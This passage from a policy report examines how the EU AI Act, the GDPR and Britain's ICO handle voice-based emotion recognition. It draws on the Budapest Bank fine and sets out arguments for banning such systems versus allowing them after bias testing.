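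Another amendment should make audits easier. To compare errors between groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to which group, but data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin. The new Article 4a lets suppliers and users of AI systems process such information when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the information once they have corrected the bias.

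That first condition should be easy to meet for cultural differences in expression, since a synthetic voice can't show how people from a given country really sound when they are angry. But another condition bars the company from giving other parties access to the sensitive data, which could make it difficult to hire an independent auditor.

### The Hungarian bank

Before the Act existed, the Hungarian data protection authority, NAIH, took action against Budapest Bank for analysing emotions. It applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. According to NAIH's summary on the EDPB site, it learned of the bank's nightly voice analysis during another procedure and opened an investigation in 2021 without waiting for a complaint.

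The bank concluded in its own risk assessment that the analysis posed a high risk to people's rights. It also stated that the system made no automated decisions, but the authority did not accept this, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

In February 2022, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to bring the rest of the processing into line with the GDPR. It also fined the bank a record 250 million forints (NAIH, 2023). A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

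Accuracy was a secondary issue in the decision. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) reports that the full decision criticised how poorly the software predicted emotions. The authority's summary doesn't mention culture, and the breaches it lists concern matters such as the legal basis for the analysis, openness with customers and their right to object.

Under the Act, a bank may still rank its customers by how angry they sound, if it also complies with the GDPR. But Budapest Bank used the results of its project to rate its call-handling staff as well, and any part of such a rating that relied on the emotion in an employee's voice would now be illegal.

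### Britain's warning

In October 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, told organisations to assess the risks of emotion analysis before using it. In the ICO's *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022), deputy commissioner Stephen Bonner said these technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever" and that he had yet to see one that met data protection requirements. The ICO was concerned that poorly developed algorithms would misread emotional cues and lead to discrimination, though the warning doesn't mention culture. It threatened to investigate organisations that acted irresponsibly but didn't ban emotion analysis.

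The ICO has published little since then to explain what would satisfy it. It promised guidance on biometric technologies for spring 2023, but its *Biometric recognition guidance impact assessment* (2024) shows that it chose to cover systems that identify people. Its current strategy, *Preventing harm, promoting trust*, describes inferences about emotions as "speculative" and in need of careful scrutiny. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), published in March, lists no work on such inferences. In May, the ICO (2026) again named a code of practice on AI among its plans for the coming year, and that code could provide the missing explanation.

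For now, general data protection law lets a British employer try to justify scoring workers' voices. Fines for breaches can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). People affected by an automated decision have the right to be told about it, get a meaningful human review and challenge the outcome. These rights could help a worker whose bonus comes straight from a formula. They may help less if a supervisor considers the score before deciding, because the employer can then argue that a person made the decision.

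A cultural audit could matter more to a worker in Britain than to one in the EU, because the British worker may need evidence that the software is unfair, while the EU worker only needs to show that it infers emotions from employees' voices. British employees would struggle to get that evidence, since many don't know what data their employer collects.

### Prohibition or conditional use

Legislators who allow emotion-recognition systems under certain conditions assume that suppliers can find and fix the problems by testing. Testing can resolve only some of the concerns in recital 44 of the EU AI Act.

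| Reason for concern | What testing could do about it |
|---|---|
| Expression varies across cultures | Measure each group's errors against labels from its own community |
| Expression varies within one person | Check whether comparing people with their own ordinary voice reduces errors |
| Limited reliability and generalisability | Measure errors on the calls and people the system will score |
| Lack of specificity | Little, because labels don't show what a speaker felt |
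| Intrusion | Nothing, since a more accurate system reveals more |
| Unequal power | Nothing |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, argues for prohibition in its comments to the Dutch data protection authority. EPIC says that emotion-recognition tools rest on discredited claims that particular facial expressions match particular emotions in every culture, that they are biased, and that employers and schools use them to control people. The point about control doesn't depend on the science. The scientific part of the argument is weaker for voices, because a system trained on listeners' labels doesn't have to assume that anger sounds the same everywhere. It can learn different patterns for different cultures if its training data include them.

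A ban is also much easier to enforce than conditions on accuracy. To enforce a ban, a regulator has to establish what a system is for. Conditions on accuracy require somebody to collect and label thousands of calls from each cultural group, and no published audit of a speech system has yet done all of that work.

The main argument against a ban is that it also rules out effective systems that people might want, such as private coaching for staff who worry about how they come across. A ban may also lead employers to use transcripts instead, which can also be biased. There is still little evidence that voice analysis has cost workers money because of their culture, so a ban would be premature if that were the only reason for it.

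For employees, power and privacy are stronger reasons for the ban than cultural differences, and they would justify it even if every cultural gap disappeared. For customers, the imbalance of power is usually smaller, and the evidence on culture supports testing a system before a company relies on it. But the EU's testing duties don't begin until December 2027. Until then, a bank that tells its customers about the analysis and complies with the GDPR can rank them by how angry they sound without first meeting the AI Act's bias-testing requirement.
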